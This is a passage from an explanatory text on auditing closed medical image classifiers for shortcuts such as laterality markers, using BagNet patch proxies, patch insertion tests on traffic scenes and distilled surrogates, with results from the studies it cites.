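The averaging also limits what BagNet can learn. In the earlier LIME example, Model B reacted strongly to a marker only when the lungs were also visible. A BagNet cannot reproduce that interaction in its log-odds if the marker and the lungs lie in different patches. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

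### How a small marker can decide the score

Suppose an X-ray has 198 patches. Four touch a laterality marker and score 40 each, and the other 194 score −0.5 each, which is mild evidence against disease. The scores add up to 160 − 97 = 63. The average is 63/198, or about 0.32, which corresponds to a disease probability of 0.58. With a threshold of 0.5, the model predicts disease.

If the four marker patches had scored −0.5 like the others, the average would have been −0.5 and the probability 0.38. The marker therefore reverses the answer even though it touches only 2% of the patches. Any score above about 24 on each marker patch would have reversed it. The heatmap would show four bright cells in the corner against a faint, even background.

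A tiny marker could realistically appear in four patches. BagNet's patches overlap, each starting 8 pixels after the previous one, so with 17-pixel patches most points in the image lie in four of them.

On everyday photographs, decisions seem to depend less on a few extreme patches. When Brendel and Bethge reduced every patch score of the 33-pixel BagNet to 0 or 1, its accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points for some cut-offs. An auditor could similarly cap the patch scores and look more closely at images whose answer reverses. In the example, a cap of 5 would lower the average to −0.39 and reverse the answer.

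Brendel and Bethge trained their networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 17-pixel version ranked the right label among its top five for 80.5% of images, about the same as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, and the 33-pixel version did so for 87.6%. Its highest-scoring patches showed some shortcuts. The network often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It recognised book jackets mainly by their lettering, and misclassified a miniskirt as a book jacket in an image with prominent letters. A text tag on a radiograph could similarly mislead a diagnostic model.

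### Patch models trained on medical images

Several groups have trained patch models on medical images for diagnosis or research rather than to audit closed models. The accuracy of these patch models still matters to an auditor, because a proxy that performs much worse than the closed model has probably missed something the closed model uses.

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse BagNet to detect early diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023) had applied this BagNet variant to the same disease. During training, a penalty on the total size of the patch scores pushes most of them towards zero, so a few patches account for the decision.

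The 2024 study that gave the receptive field of ResNet-50 also introduced Proto-BagNet, a model that detects drusen (deposits under the retina) in optical coherence tomography (OCT) images, which show the retina in cross-section. The model compares patches of an image with ten learned examples, five for each class, and scores the image by the five closest matches to each example. To check whether the matching regions were enough to explain the model's predictions, the researchers covered the rest of each image, and the AUC stayed at 0.992.

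For chest X-rays, *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) cuts each 512-pixel image into 64 separate squares, runs an ordinary EfficientNetV2-S network on each, and averages the scores. For skin lesions, *Edge- and Color–Texture-Aware Bag-of-Local-Features Model* (Liu and Suzuki, 2025) extends the 33-pixel BagNet with components for learning about edges and colour texture.

| Patch model | Task | Measure | Patch model's result | Ordinary network's result |
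|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse BagNet | Early diabetic retinopathy | Accuracy | 0.906 | 0.914 (ResNet-50) |
| Sparse BagNet | Early diabetic retinopathy | AUC | 0.904 | 0.935 (ResNet-50) |
| Proto-BagNet | Drusen in OCT | Accuracy | 0.968 | 0.994 (ResNet-50) |
| Plain BagNet | Drusen in OCT | Accuracy | 0.988 | 0.994 (ResNet-50) |
| MedicalPatchNet | 14 chest X-ray labels | AUC | 0.902 | 0.911 (EfficientNetV2-S) |
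| Extended BagNet | Seven types of skin lesion | Accuracy | 0.877 | 0.857 (vision transformer) |

The differences are mostly small, but even a small one can mean several times as many errors. On the 498 OCT test images, Proto-BagNet made about 16 errors and the ResNet-50 about 3. For retinopathy, the gap is clearer in AUC than in accuracy. On ten outside collections, each of the two models had the higher accuracy on five, while the ResNet-50 had the higher AUC on six. The skin model's lead cannot be credited to small patches alone, because the model also has extra components and a special training method. However, its accuracy fell when Liu and Suzuki added layers that combined information from across the image.

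Whether small patches suffice depends on the disease. Early retinopathy and drusen appear as small spots that fit in a 33-pixel patch. The retinopathy team expects poorer explanations for advanced disease, which can damage large parts of the retina. On chest X-rays, MedicalPatchNet matched the ordinary network on most findings but not on pneumonia, for which larger patches worked noticeably better. MedicalPatchNet also cannot combine signs from distant regions, such as an enlarged heart and changes in both lungs, which together suggest congestion.

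BagNets can also locate information that doctors do not know how to read. Ophthalmologists generally cannot tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but neural networks can. In *Interpretable Gender Classification from Retinal Fundus Images Using BagNets*, Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues (2021) found that a BagNet did this about as well as the more complex Inception-v3. Patches from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, mostly gave evidence that the patient was male, while patches from the macula, the centre of sharp vision, mostly gave evidence that the patient was female. Retinal models could therefore use sex as a shortcut, as the COVID-19 detectors could.

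The BagNet did not show which features of the disc and macula differ. In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used heatmaps from a different network only to generate hypotheses about such features. They measured many properties of the retina on 100 images that were new to the network, kept the promising ones, and tested those again on another 400. The area around the optic disc, for example, was slightly darker in men. An auditor can likewise use a bright patch on a proxy's heatmap to decide where to look, but needs a separate test to establish what matters there.

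### Reading a patch model's heatmap for shortcuts

A patch model can make a medical shortcut visible. Wienholt and colleagues show an X-ray that both MedicalPatchNet and the ordinary network wrongly classified as showing a collapsed lung. MedicalPatchNet's heatmap traced the chest drain. Three standard heatmap methods, applied to the ordinary network, also highlighted the drain but outlined it less clearly. This is one example, and the researchers did not remove the drain to measure its effect, but it fits the earlier evidence that classifiers for collapsed lungs can learn to recognise the treatment.

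Most evaluations of heatmaps from patch-based models measure how often they highlight the disease. In the retinopathy study, 94% of the regions that the sparse BagNet marked contained a lesion that ophthalmologists had annotated, compared with 66% for a standard heatmap method applied to the ResNet-50. On chest X-rays, the brightest point of MedicalPatchNet's heatmap fell inside the radiologists' outline of the disease in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for the best heatmap method on the ordinary network.

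Such figures do not measure how well a heatmap exposes shortcuts. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of an imaginary classifier that detects fractures only from the letters "R" and "L". A method that highlights bones at random would score better than one that correctly highlights the letters, because only the random method would ever hit a fracture. The team left the edges of the X-rays in the model's input so that markers and borders could show up in the heatmaps if the model used them.

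### Whether other networks use the same patches

A BagNet's heatmap is exact only for the BagNet itself, so it is useful for auditing a closed model only if that model also depends on the patches the heatmap highlights.

Brendel and Bethge tested this on photographs with four ordinary networks. They used a BagNet's heatmap to rank squares 8 pixels wide, masked the top 100 (about an eighth of the picture), and measured the probability that each network still assigned to its original answer. A larger drop means that the heatmap highlighted regions the network relied on. When the squares were ranked by the 17-pixel BagNet's heatmap, the probability fell to 0.263 for ResNet-50 and 0.326 for DenseNet-169. The best of four methods with full access to those networks' internals lowered it only to 0.379 and 0.423. The BagNet had no access to the networks, although it had been trained on the same kind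 of photographs.

This is encouraging for proxies, but the masked squares probably showed the most recognisable parts of the object, which any good classifier needs. Two networks could both rely on those parts while only one also relied on a marker in the corner. The similarity to BagNet was also weaker in deeper networks, which combined distant parts of the image more and were less sensitive to the masking. By contrast, VGG-16, an older network, showed little interaction between parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart. It classified 79.4% of photographs correctly after a procedure had scrambled their overall shapes but kept their local texture, compared with 90.1% of the originals.

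The nearest medical evidence comes from Liu and Suzuki. They masked the patches that their skin model ranked highest and then tested a vision transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image. Masking 20 of these patches reduced the transformer's performance substantially, while masking 20 random patches made almost no difference. The patches also had a larger effect than those chosen with a standard heatmap of a ResNet-50, which is a fairer comparison because many random patches show only healthy skin. However, the result concerns patches that help with diagnosis, and Liu and Suzuki did not test whether a shortcut in one model was also a shortcut in the other. They also trained both models themselves.

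### The patch insertion test on traffic scenes

*Patch Shortcuts* (Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, 2021) used a BagNet to find shortcuts in another model. The researchers worked with traffic scenes, not medical images. Their closed model was a ResNet-50 that they had trained themselves but examined only through its outputs, and they had all of its training data.

The images came from A2D2, a public driving dataset of 41,277 images with a label for each pixel. The task was to decide whether a scene contained a car. Images with at least 2% car pixels counted as "car", those with at most 0.3% counted as "no car", and the researchers discarded the rest. The networks learned only from these yes-or-no labels, so the pixel labels remained available for the audit.

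The researchers first trained a BagNet with 17-pixel patches on the same images and labels as the closed model, a ResNet-50. The BagNet's test accuracy was 97.0%, against 97.5% for the ResNet-50. The two networks shared only the task and the data, so the BagNet was a proxy in the strict sense.

Next, they automatically searched the test images for patches that the BagNet mistook for evidence of a car. Each selected patch had a "car" score in the top 1% of all patches and, according to the annotations, contained no part of a car. Many showed vegetation, buildings or rubbish bins, and strong edges such as kerbs were common. Most of the patches came from the sides of the road.

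Finally, they tested these patches on the closed model. They took car-free images that at least one of the networks had classified correctly and copied the suspicious patch from each. They then pasted it into the same image at each of the 198 positions in the BagNet's 11 by 18 grid, one position at a time. One of the 198 versions was always the original image, because there the patch replaced itself. An insertion counted as successful if the network then classified the image as containing a car.

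Inserting the patches raised the share of false positives from 10% to 20% for the closed model and from 37% to 65% for the BagNet. Some of what the BagNet had learned therefore also affected the closed model, although the two networks had no connection. The effect on the closed model was much weaker, partly because the researchers had chosen the patches by the BagNet's scores.

The starting error rates of 10% and 37% also imply that the closed model and the BagNet disagreed on about 47% of these images, although their overall accuracies were almost the same. The two rates can be added because at least one network had to be right about each image, so they were never both wrong on the same one. The selection favoured such disagreements, since it looked for images with patches likely to mislead the BagNet. But those are the images that matter in an audit, and on them the proxy was a poor copy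 of the closed model.

### What the controls show

A pasted square can change a network's output for reasons unrelated to a learned shortcut. It hides the image content underneath and creates artificial edges. The edited image may also look unlike anything in the training data. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, a study of skin cancer classifiers, raises this concern about covering parts of an image with grey boxes.

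Rosenzweig and colleagues therefore pasted three other kinds of patch. Random patches also showed no car, but had middling BagNet scores. Mean-filled patches were the suspicious patches with every pixel set to the patch's average colour. Shuffled patches had the original pixels in random order, which kept the colours but destroyed any shape. The table gives the number of successful insertions per image, out of 198 positions.

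| Pasted patch | Closed model, mean | Closed model, median | BagNet, mean | BagNet, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious patch | 20.59 | 17.00 | 67.42 | 28.50 |
| Random patch | 11.86 | 7.00 | 10.65 | 1.00 |
| Mean-filled patch | 7.98 | 1.67 | 16.84 | 3.50 |
| Shuffled patch | 5.27 | 1.25 | 12.24 | 1.00 |

The mean-filled and shuffled patches measure how much of the effect comes from pasting in a square of roughly the right colour. On the closed model, mean-filled patches succeeded 39% as often as intact patches, and shuffled patches 26% as often. Most of the effect therefore depends on what the patch depicts, which supports the researchers' main conclusion.

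The results for random patches warrant more caution, because these patches succeeded 58% as often as the suspicious ones on the closed model but only 16% as often on the BagNet. Almost any misplaced piece of street scene could therefore produce much of the effect on the closed model. Selecting patches with the BagNet still helped, raising the number of successful positions from about 12 to about 21. An auditor who reported only the rise from 10% to 20% would credit the suspicious patches with the whole effect.

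The patch's position also mattered. The closed model was most sensitive to patches in the lower part of the image, where cars usually appear, and especially in the oncoming lane. Patches in the upper part had almost no effect. Suspicious patches had an effect in more places than random ones, which again suggests that their content mattered. But a BagNet would give the same patch the same score anywhere in the image, although the new edges around it would also affect the scores of neighbouring patches. The closed model's output evidently depended on the patch's surroundings too, which the proxy's heatmap could not have shown.

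The experiment also leaves open whether all of these patches are shortcuts in the sense used for medical images. A kerb or a building may mislead a network because it often appears near cars in the training images, or because a 17-pixel piece of it resembles part of a car, as building windows can resemble car windows. The insertion test detects both kinds of mistake but does not distinguish between them. It also does not show that the closed model relied on kerbs when it correctly recognised real cars.

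All these figures come from one closed model and one BagNet. Rosenzweig and colleagues call this a toy task and suggest testing other datasets and types of model. They also expect more shortcuts to transfer if the proxy learns from the closed model's outputs, but they did not try this.

### Applying the test to chest radiographs

No published study appears to have taken a medical classifier through the whole procedure, but each step has been done separately. MedicalPatchNet, a patch model for chest X-rays, made a shortcut visible. Liu and Suzuki tested one model's important patches on another, and DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between radiographs on models they had trained. How the three steps would work together on a closed diagnostic model can so far only be inferred from the traffic study.

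To train the proxy, the auditor would need the closed model's training images and diagnoses, or a close substitute, and would have to choose a patch size. A 33-pixel patch covers 15% of the width of a 224-pixel radiograph but only 6% of a 512-pixel one, so it might contain a whole laterality marker in the smaller image but only part of a letter in the larger. Training versions with different patch sizes would help. If only the large-patch versions approach the closed model's accuracy, the closed model may well use features that the small-patch versions cannot represent.

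The selection step is harder to transfer. In the traffic study, pixel annotations showed which patches contained no cars. The obvious substitute in a radiograph is a *lung mask*, an outline of the lungs, and the auditor would collect high-scoring patches outside it. This would find corner markers, text tags and black borders, but a lung mask does not show where the disease is. The auditor could also collect the edge of an enlarged heart, which lies outside the lungs but is a genuine sign of disease, and would miss a chest drain that lies over the lungs, the shortcut that MedicalPatchNet exposed.

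Outlines of the disease itself would match the car annotations more closely. The CheXlocalize dataset, which Wienholt and colleagues used, provides radiologists' outlines of ten findings, including support devices such as tubes, for 902 chest X-rays. These are enough X-rays to search for suspicious patches but too few to train a proxy, though training does not require outlines.

Healthy images offer another way around the problem. If an image shows no disease, any patch in it that scores highly for disease is misleading, whether it lies inside or outside the lungs. This works for a tag that appears on both healthy and diseased patients' images, though more often on the latter. It fails for datasets like the early COVID-19 collections, in which all positive images came from different sources than the negative ones. The artefact may never appear on a healthy image in these datasets, so the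 auditor has to look for it in the positive images and needs a way to tell it apart from signs of disease. Rosenzweig and colleagues suggest grouping similar high-scoring patches and having a person inspect the groups, which would avoid the need for detailed annotations. A radiologist could probably recognise a group of metal letters or drain segments quickly.

*Mask of Truth* covered parts of chest X-rays and eye photographs without using a patch proxy. It found strong signs of shortcut learning in the chest X-rays, but accuracy on the masked images gave no such sign for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. According to the study, a model can concentrate on the correct region and still use the wrong feature within it. A filter based on lung masks would miss such cases.

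For the insertion step, the auditor would paste each suspicious patch into radiographs that the closed model had correctly classified as healthy. The skin model's grid has 625 positions for a 225-pixel image, so testing one suspicious patch and its three controls at every position on ten images would take 25,000 queries. It would make more sense to start where such objects normally appear, since no hospital would produce a radiograph with a marker in the middle of the heart. If the system returns scores, the auditor should also record the change in log-odds, whereas the traffic study counted only changed answers.

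The source of the patch can also affect the result. Rosenzweig and colleagues copied each patch within the same image, so its brightness and noise matched its surroundings. A marker cut from another hospital's radiograph would carry some of that hospital's scanner signature, and the closed model might respond to the noise instead of the letter. Pasting a plain piece of background from that radiograph in the same place would help to separate the two effects.

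The traffic controls would also need a different interpretation. A metal marker is much brighter than most of its surroundings, and a shuffled marker is still a bright square. If the closed model responds equally to the intact and the shuffled marker, the pasting may be the cause, or the model may have learned to detect bright metal in the corner regardless of the letter. Pasting equally bright squares elsewhere, and removing real markers from images that originally had them, would help distinguish these explanations.

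## Surrogates trained on the closed model's answers

The BagNet in the traffic study was trained without the closed model's scores. A surrogate *g* can instead be trained to reproduce the scores of the closed model *f*, which is called *distillation*. Rosenzweig and colleagues expected distillation to transfer more shortcuts. Most research on distillation is about compressing large networks into small ones, and in that research *f* is called the teacher and *g* the student.

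### Scores, labels and the loss

For *N* scans, the simplest approach is to train *g* to minimise the mean squared error:

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ [*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *g*(*x*ᵢ)]²

This works poorly for scores close to 0 or 1. This loss barely distinguishes scores of 0.99 and 0.9999, although their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. The auditor can convert each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fit the surrogate to those instead. Many studies use a *temperature* *τ*, which divides the log-odds of both models before the loss compares their scores. At *τ* = 4, log-odds of 4 and 8 become scores of 0.73 and 0.88, instead of 0.982 and 0.9997.

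Both methods need precise scores. A product that rounds its scores to two decimals would have shown only a drop from 1.00 to 0.99 for the positive image in DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap.

A product that returns only yes or no reveals far less about its model than one that returns a probability. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a linear model. If the log-odds are a constant plus a weighted sum of *m* features, the probabilities for *m* + 1 sufficiently different images provide enough equations to calculate every weight. Yes-or-no answers provide only inequalities, which many sets of weights satisfy.

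Suppose a closed model's log-odds are −2 + 3 × marker + 1 × opacity, where marker is a hospital's tag and opacity is a white patch in the lung. The auditor doesn't know this formula and submits three scans.

| Scan | Marker | Opacity | Log-odds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 2 | disease |
| 2 | no | no | −2 | no disease |
| 3 | no | yes | −1 | no disease |

Only the correct formula fits all three log-odds, but the incorrect formula −3.5 + 1 × marker + 3 × opacity also fits all three labels. It makes the opacity three times as important as the marker, while in the correct formula the marker is three times as important as the opacity.

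However, the auditor can't use scores to separate the two weights if the marker and the opacity always appear together. Without scan 3, the auditor can work out that the weights add up to 4, but not what each one is.

*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) measured the difference between learning from scores and learning from labels in real neural networks that identified web services from encrypted internet traffic. The study distilled equally accurate teachers into identical small students. It then ranked connections by how unfamiliar they seemed to each student and checked whether this ranking matched the student's own teacher's more closely than another teacher's. For two teachers that differed only in their random starting point, learning from scores shifted the rank correlation towards the student's own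 teacher by 0.022 and 0.019. A student that learned only from a teacher's labels showed no shift, although it was as accurate as a student trained without a teacher. The shifts from scores are small, but they confirm that scores can carry information specific to one model.

### Distill-and-Compare

The best-known use of distillation for auditing is *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017), which audits risk scores used in policing, criminal justice and lending. It assumes that the auditor cannot submit new cases and has only a table of past cases with their features, the closed model's scores and the true outcomes.

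Tan and colleagues train two transparent models on this table. The *mimic model* learns to reproduce the closed model's scores, and the *outcome model* learns to predict what really happened. Both have the same additive form:

*g* = *h*₀ + *h*₁(*x*₁) + *h*₂(*x*₂) + …

Each *h* is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and the sum can also include terms for pairs of features. Because the contributions add up, the auditor can subtract one model's curve from the other's. If the mimic's curve is higher at some value of a feature, the closed model assigns more risk to that value than the outcomes justify. Confidence intervals help separate real differences from noise. When a closed model's scores are not linearly related to the observed risk, Tan and colleagues first rescale them so that the two sets of curves are comparable.

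They tested the method on two models whose workings were partly known. One was a published formula for weapon possession that adds 3, 1 and 1 points for three circumstances of a police stop. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said the score used eight of them. The mimic's curves were flat for the other eight, which included race and sex, although the outcome model used them. So the mimic did not pick up features merely because they predicted the outcome.

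The method is less conclusive for a truly closed model such as COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. Its mimic and outcome models agreed closely on the effect of prior offences, but the mimic assigned more risk to African Americans, and less to white people, than the outcome model did. Tan and colleagues list several possible reasons for such differences, including small groups in the data, a closed model with a simpler form, and features missing from the table. They say further tests would be needed to distinguish between these.

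They propose a test for the last of these reasons. If the closed model used a feature that the table lacks, and that feature also helps predict the outcome, both transparent models should make larger errors on the same cases, so their errors should be positively correlated. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, while for the other three scores they audited, the correlation was at or near zero. No mimic of COMPAS, not even a random forest, had a typical error much below 2 points on the 10-point scale. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, which also suggests that the problem was missing features rather than too few cases.

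The test can miss shortcuts because it detects a missing feature only if the feature predicts the outcome in the audit data. Suppose a hospital tag predicted disease in the closed model's training data but doesn't in the auditor's data. Leaving the tag out of the table then causes errors in the mimic model but not in the outcome model. The two models' errors are uncorrelated, so the test doesn't detect the missing tag.

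### What an imaging version would need

Distill-and-Compare needs a table of features. For radiographs, an auditor could create one by recording each scan's signs of disease, such as opacities and heart size, and suspected shortcuts, such as the scanner, the text tag and any chest drain. The auditor would then train one additive model to predict the closed model's scores from these features and another to predict the diagnoses.

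Comparing the mimic and outcome models would be particularly useful here. Patients with a PORTABLE tag are sicker on average, in ways the table won't fully capture, so both models would give the tag some weight even if the closed model ignored it. Much more weight in the mimic than in the outcome model is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the mimic's weight alone. But if the tag predicts disease equally well in both sets of data, the mimic may give it no more weight than the outcome model does, even if the closed model relies on it. The missing-feature test would probably be positive for almost any such table, because the closed model's input is the whole image.

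The auditor could instead train *g* directly on the pixels. Tan and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to compare two ordinary neural networks, but with two BagNets the auditor could subtract one heatmap from the other.

### Experts that use named concepts

A third option is to have a network fill in the columns. *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier's decisions with named concepts instead of highlighted pixels. A small component is first trained to take the classifier's internal features as input and predict whether each concept is present, for example a blue-whitish veil over a skin lesion. The method keeps only the concepts that this component predicts with an accuracy or AUC of at least 0.7.

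A selector then uses the concepts to choose a share of the images for the first *expert*, a small model that learns to reproduce the network's output on those images and expresses each decision as a logical rule. A new version of the network's final layers learns whatever the expert left unexplained, and the procedure repeats with a second selector and expert. It stops when the experts together cover at least 90% of the images. Several experts can match the network's output more closely than one, because the network may use different signs for different patients.

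Ghosh and colleagues applied this to three medical tasks.

| Task | Original network, AUC | Experts, AUC | Images covered | Experts plus remainder, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions, SIIM-ISIC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 94% | 0.82 |
| Fluid around the lungs, MIMIC-CXR | 0.91 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.86 |

The experts lost little performance, partly because the hardest images went to the remainder. These figures measure the experts' diagnostic performance, not their agreement with the network.

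Ghosh and colleagues tested removing shortcuts only on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with artificial backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds in forest. The original network recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land. The expert's rule for a waterbird the network had mistaken for a landbird included the concept "forest". They then retrained the network with extra layers that remove the statistical influence of the background. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose to 94.4%, compared with 63.7% for standard training, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.0%.

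Finally, they extracted new experts, and no background concepts appeared in the rules. But the background concepts had fallen below the 0.7 threshold after retraining, so the new experts could not have used them anyway. The improvement in the worst group is much better evidence than this check.

This procedure uses the network's internal features, and the repair changes its weights, so an auditor could not apply it to a fully closed product. The auditor could predict the concepts with a separate network and distil only the closed model's scores, but would then not learn which concepts the closed model represents internally. Either way, a shortcut can appear in a rule only if someone included it in the list of concepts.

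### How closely students copy teachers

All these methods assume that *g* resembles *f*. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this by counting how often teacher and student gave the same top answer on new data. For a small network that read handwritten digits, agreement exceeded 99% when the student had enough images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the best of many training recipes reached about 86%. On ImageNet, a student with the same design as its teacher reached 85.5%. Diagnostic models with two possible answers will usually agree more often, if only because there are fewer ways to disagree. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement fell short of 100% at every dataset size it tested.

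The students failed to match their teachers mainly because training did not find the right weights. Lack of capacity was not the main cause, since students identical in design to their teachers also failed. In one experiment the student matched its teacher on only 79% of the images it was learning from, and on 83% after training for more than 16 times as long. Starting the student close to the teacher's final weights solved the problem, but an auditor of a closed model does not have those weights.

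Agreement also overstates how much the student learned from its particular teacher, because good models tend to agree with each other by getting the answers right. Stanton and colleagues distilled other students from a different teacher, and those students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own student did.

Ojha and colleagues therefore looked for more specific similarities and compared each distilled student with an independent student, trained without a teacher. They trained one teacher to ignore changes in colour, brightness and contrast. It gave the same answer to an image and its altered copy 92.5% of the time, against 71.3% for the independent student. A student that learned from the teacher's scores reached 82.1%, about halfway between the two, without seeing any altered images. The figure was considerably lower for a student whose teacher lacked this training,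 so the effect came from the teacher. Heatmaps of distilled students also resembled the teacher's more often than those of independent students did.

Students can also pick up a teacher's faults. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to classify gender from photographs of faces, using images that made it less accurate for one racial group. A student trained without the teacher on a more balanced set of images was about equally accurate for all groups. When a student learned from the teacher on the same balanced images, its accuracy improved overall, but it improved less for that group. This is encouraging for an audit because the bias came from the teacher and not from the student's own images.

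Ojha and colleagues found much weaker transfer from teacher to student when the teacher was a transformer and the student was a convolutional network. An auditor who does not know the design of a closed product cannot rule out this mismatch.

The largest study of the question, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025), reports less encouraging results. It trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text, and compared distilled students with independently trained models and with students whose teacher had been replaced by a uniform target that carried no information. Distillation often made students only slightly more similar to the teacher, and the effect was inconsistent across datasets. Where similarity clearly increased, it often increased more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right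 ones. That may help an auditor, who is looking for errors, but the study did not test whether shortcuts caused these errors.

The evidence on temperature conflicts. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that raising it reduced the transfer. In Abbasi's main comparison, students followed their own teacher at a temperature of 4 but not at 1, where the teacher's scores were so extreme that they added little information beyond the labels. An auditor should probably try several temperatures and keep the one that gives the highest fidelity on images held back from training.

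### Whether shortcuts carry over

A surrogate can also rely on a shortcut that the closed model ignores. Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) produced this failure deliberately in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*. They used networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs as teachers and distilled each one into a smaller student using pictures of five kinds of wading bird. They pasted a handwritten digit into the corner of some or all of the pictures. Each kind of bird had its own digit during distillation, but the digits in the test images were random. The table gives test accuracy for students that learned only from the teacher's outputs, where guessing would score 20%.

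| Teacher and student | Teacher, digits on all images | Student, no digits | Student, digits on half | Student, digits on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, smaller ResNet18 | 97.2% | 90.8% | 83.9% | 45.6% |
| WideResNet101, MobileNet | 98.4% | 90.0% | 62.7% | 32.0% |
| Vision transformer, EfficientFormer | 99.6% | 91.9% | 72.7% | 24.0% |

The teachers made almost no use of the digits. The students learned to use them because, on the distillation images, the digit predicted the teacher's answer as well as the bird did and was apparently easier to learn. When Chormai and colleagues replaced or covered parts of the pictures, these students responded mainly to the corner with the digit. An auditor who inspected only the student would have wrongly concluded that the teacher used a shortcut. The same problem arises in the earlier example if scan 3 is left out, because the marker and the opacity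 then always appear together.

One distillation method, SubDistill, held up much better and reached 86.4% accuracy for the first pair in the table when every image had a digit. But it aligns the student with the teacher's internal layers, which a closed model does not expose.

Even when *f* uses the shortcut, *g* may rely on it more than *f* does. Abbasi added an artificial feature to the traffic data that indicated the right class most of the time, then measured how much performance fell when the feature indicated a wrong class instead. When the feature was 90% reliable, performance fell by 0.103 for the teacher and 0.196 for the distilled student, on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell by 0.185 for a student of the same size trained without a teacher. The students' reliance on the feature therefore depended on their size and hardly at all on the teacher, so the auditor can't use *g* to measure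 how strongly *f* relies on the shortcut.

Abbasi also distilled teachers that relied on the feature into students whose training data lacked it. These students were slightly more over-confident than students of a teacher without the shortcut, but nobody could tell why by examining them. A surrogate trained on audit images without the artefact will likewise fail to reveal the shortcut.

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, found a similar loss of robustness in text models and image classifiers. Many of their teachers had been trained with methods that reduce reliance on spurious features, but the students often relied on such features more than the teachers did. Robustness transferred better when the two models were similar in size. Improving the training data helped most. For images, this meant using equal numbers from each combination of label and spurious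 feature. With better data for both models, the average gap between teacher and student in vulnerability to spurious features fell from 12.7 to 8.2 percentage points.

There is less evidence from medical images. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) planted synthetic shortcuts in chest X-rays and skin images and trained students on them. It recommends removing the most easily identified shortcuts from the teacher's training data first, because these do the most harm. The method uses the teacher's internal layers to make students more robust, so the paper provides little evidence about whether a student trained on scores alone would expose a shortcut in a closed diagnostic model.

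### Distilled surrogate or proxy

A proxy can learn the shortcut only from data in which the artefact accompanies the disease. A distilled surrogate should instead be trained on data in which the two occur independently. If the auditor's images include healthy patients with the tag and diseased patients without it, the tag no longer predicts the diagnosis, so a proxy trained on these images would learn to ignore it. A distilled surrogate should still give the tag weight if the closed model's scores rise whenever the tag is present.

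Distillation is therefore the better source of evidence about a particular model, provided that the auditor has such images and *g* copies *f* well enough. When the tag and the disease always occur together, the distilled surrogate has no clear advantage, because both kinds of surrogate may learn a shortcut that *f* does not use.

The auditor can check how much the scores contributed by training a second copy of *g* on the diagnoses of the same images instead of *f*'s scores. If the distilled copy is no closer to *f* than the second copy on new images, it has learned nothing specific from the scores that the test can detect. The check needs no extra queries beyond those for the test images, which should include unusual images as well as ordinary ones. Ojha and colleagues found that distilled and independent students agreed with an ImageNet teacher about equally often on ordinary photographs,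 but that distillation raised agreement on drawings and silhouettes.

### Audit images and queries

Most of the audit images should resemble real scans. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, adding random noise or unrelated pictures of house numbers made the student worse at matching its teacher. New images from the same source as the teacher's training data produced a closer match than the training images did, and using both worked best. An auditor who has the closed model's training scans should therefore add other scans that the model was not trained on.

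Within that set, the auditor should look for *bias-conflicting images*, in which the artefact and the disease point to different labels. Even a modest share may help. Chormai and colleagues' first student was 83.9% accurate when half of the distillation images had a digit, against 45.6% when all of them did, although the images without digits only lacked the artefact and were not bias-conflicting. The auditor should report fidelity on the bias-conflicting images separately, since there may be too few of them to affect the overall figure.

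The number of queries needed depends mostly on the form of *g*. An additive model with a dozen columns may need only a few thousand scans. For COMPAS, cutting the training data to 1,000 people increased the mimic's error only from 2.0 to 2.1, although missing features may have concealed any benefit from more data. A network that learns from pixels needs far more images. Stanton and colleagues used 60,000 images of digits, plus up to about 700,000 from a larger collection, to reach 99% agreement with a very small teacher.

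Distillation takes one query per image, so the queries needed for 50 typical LIME heatmaps would cover about 50,000 scans. The auditor can also retrain *g* on the recorded scores from different random starting points to measure how stable its explanations are, without further queries. A hospital that has stored a product's past scores alongside the scans may not need any new queries, though it would have to check that the product's software had not changed since then.

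## Scanner signatures spread over the whole image

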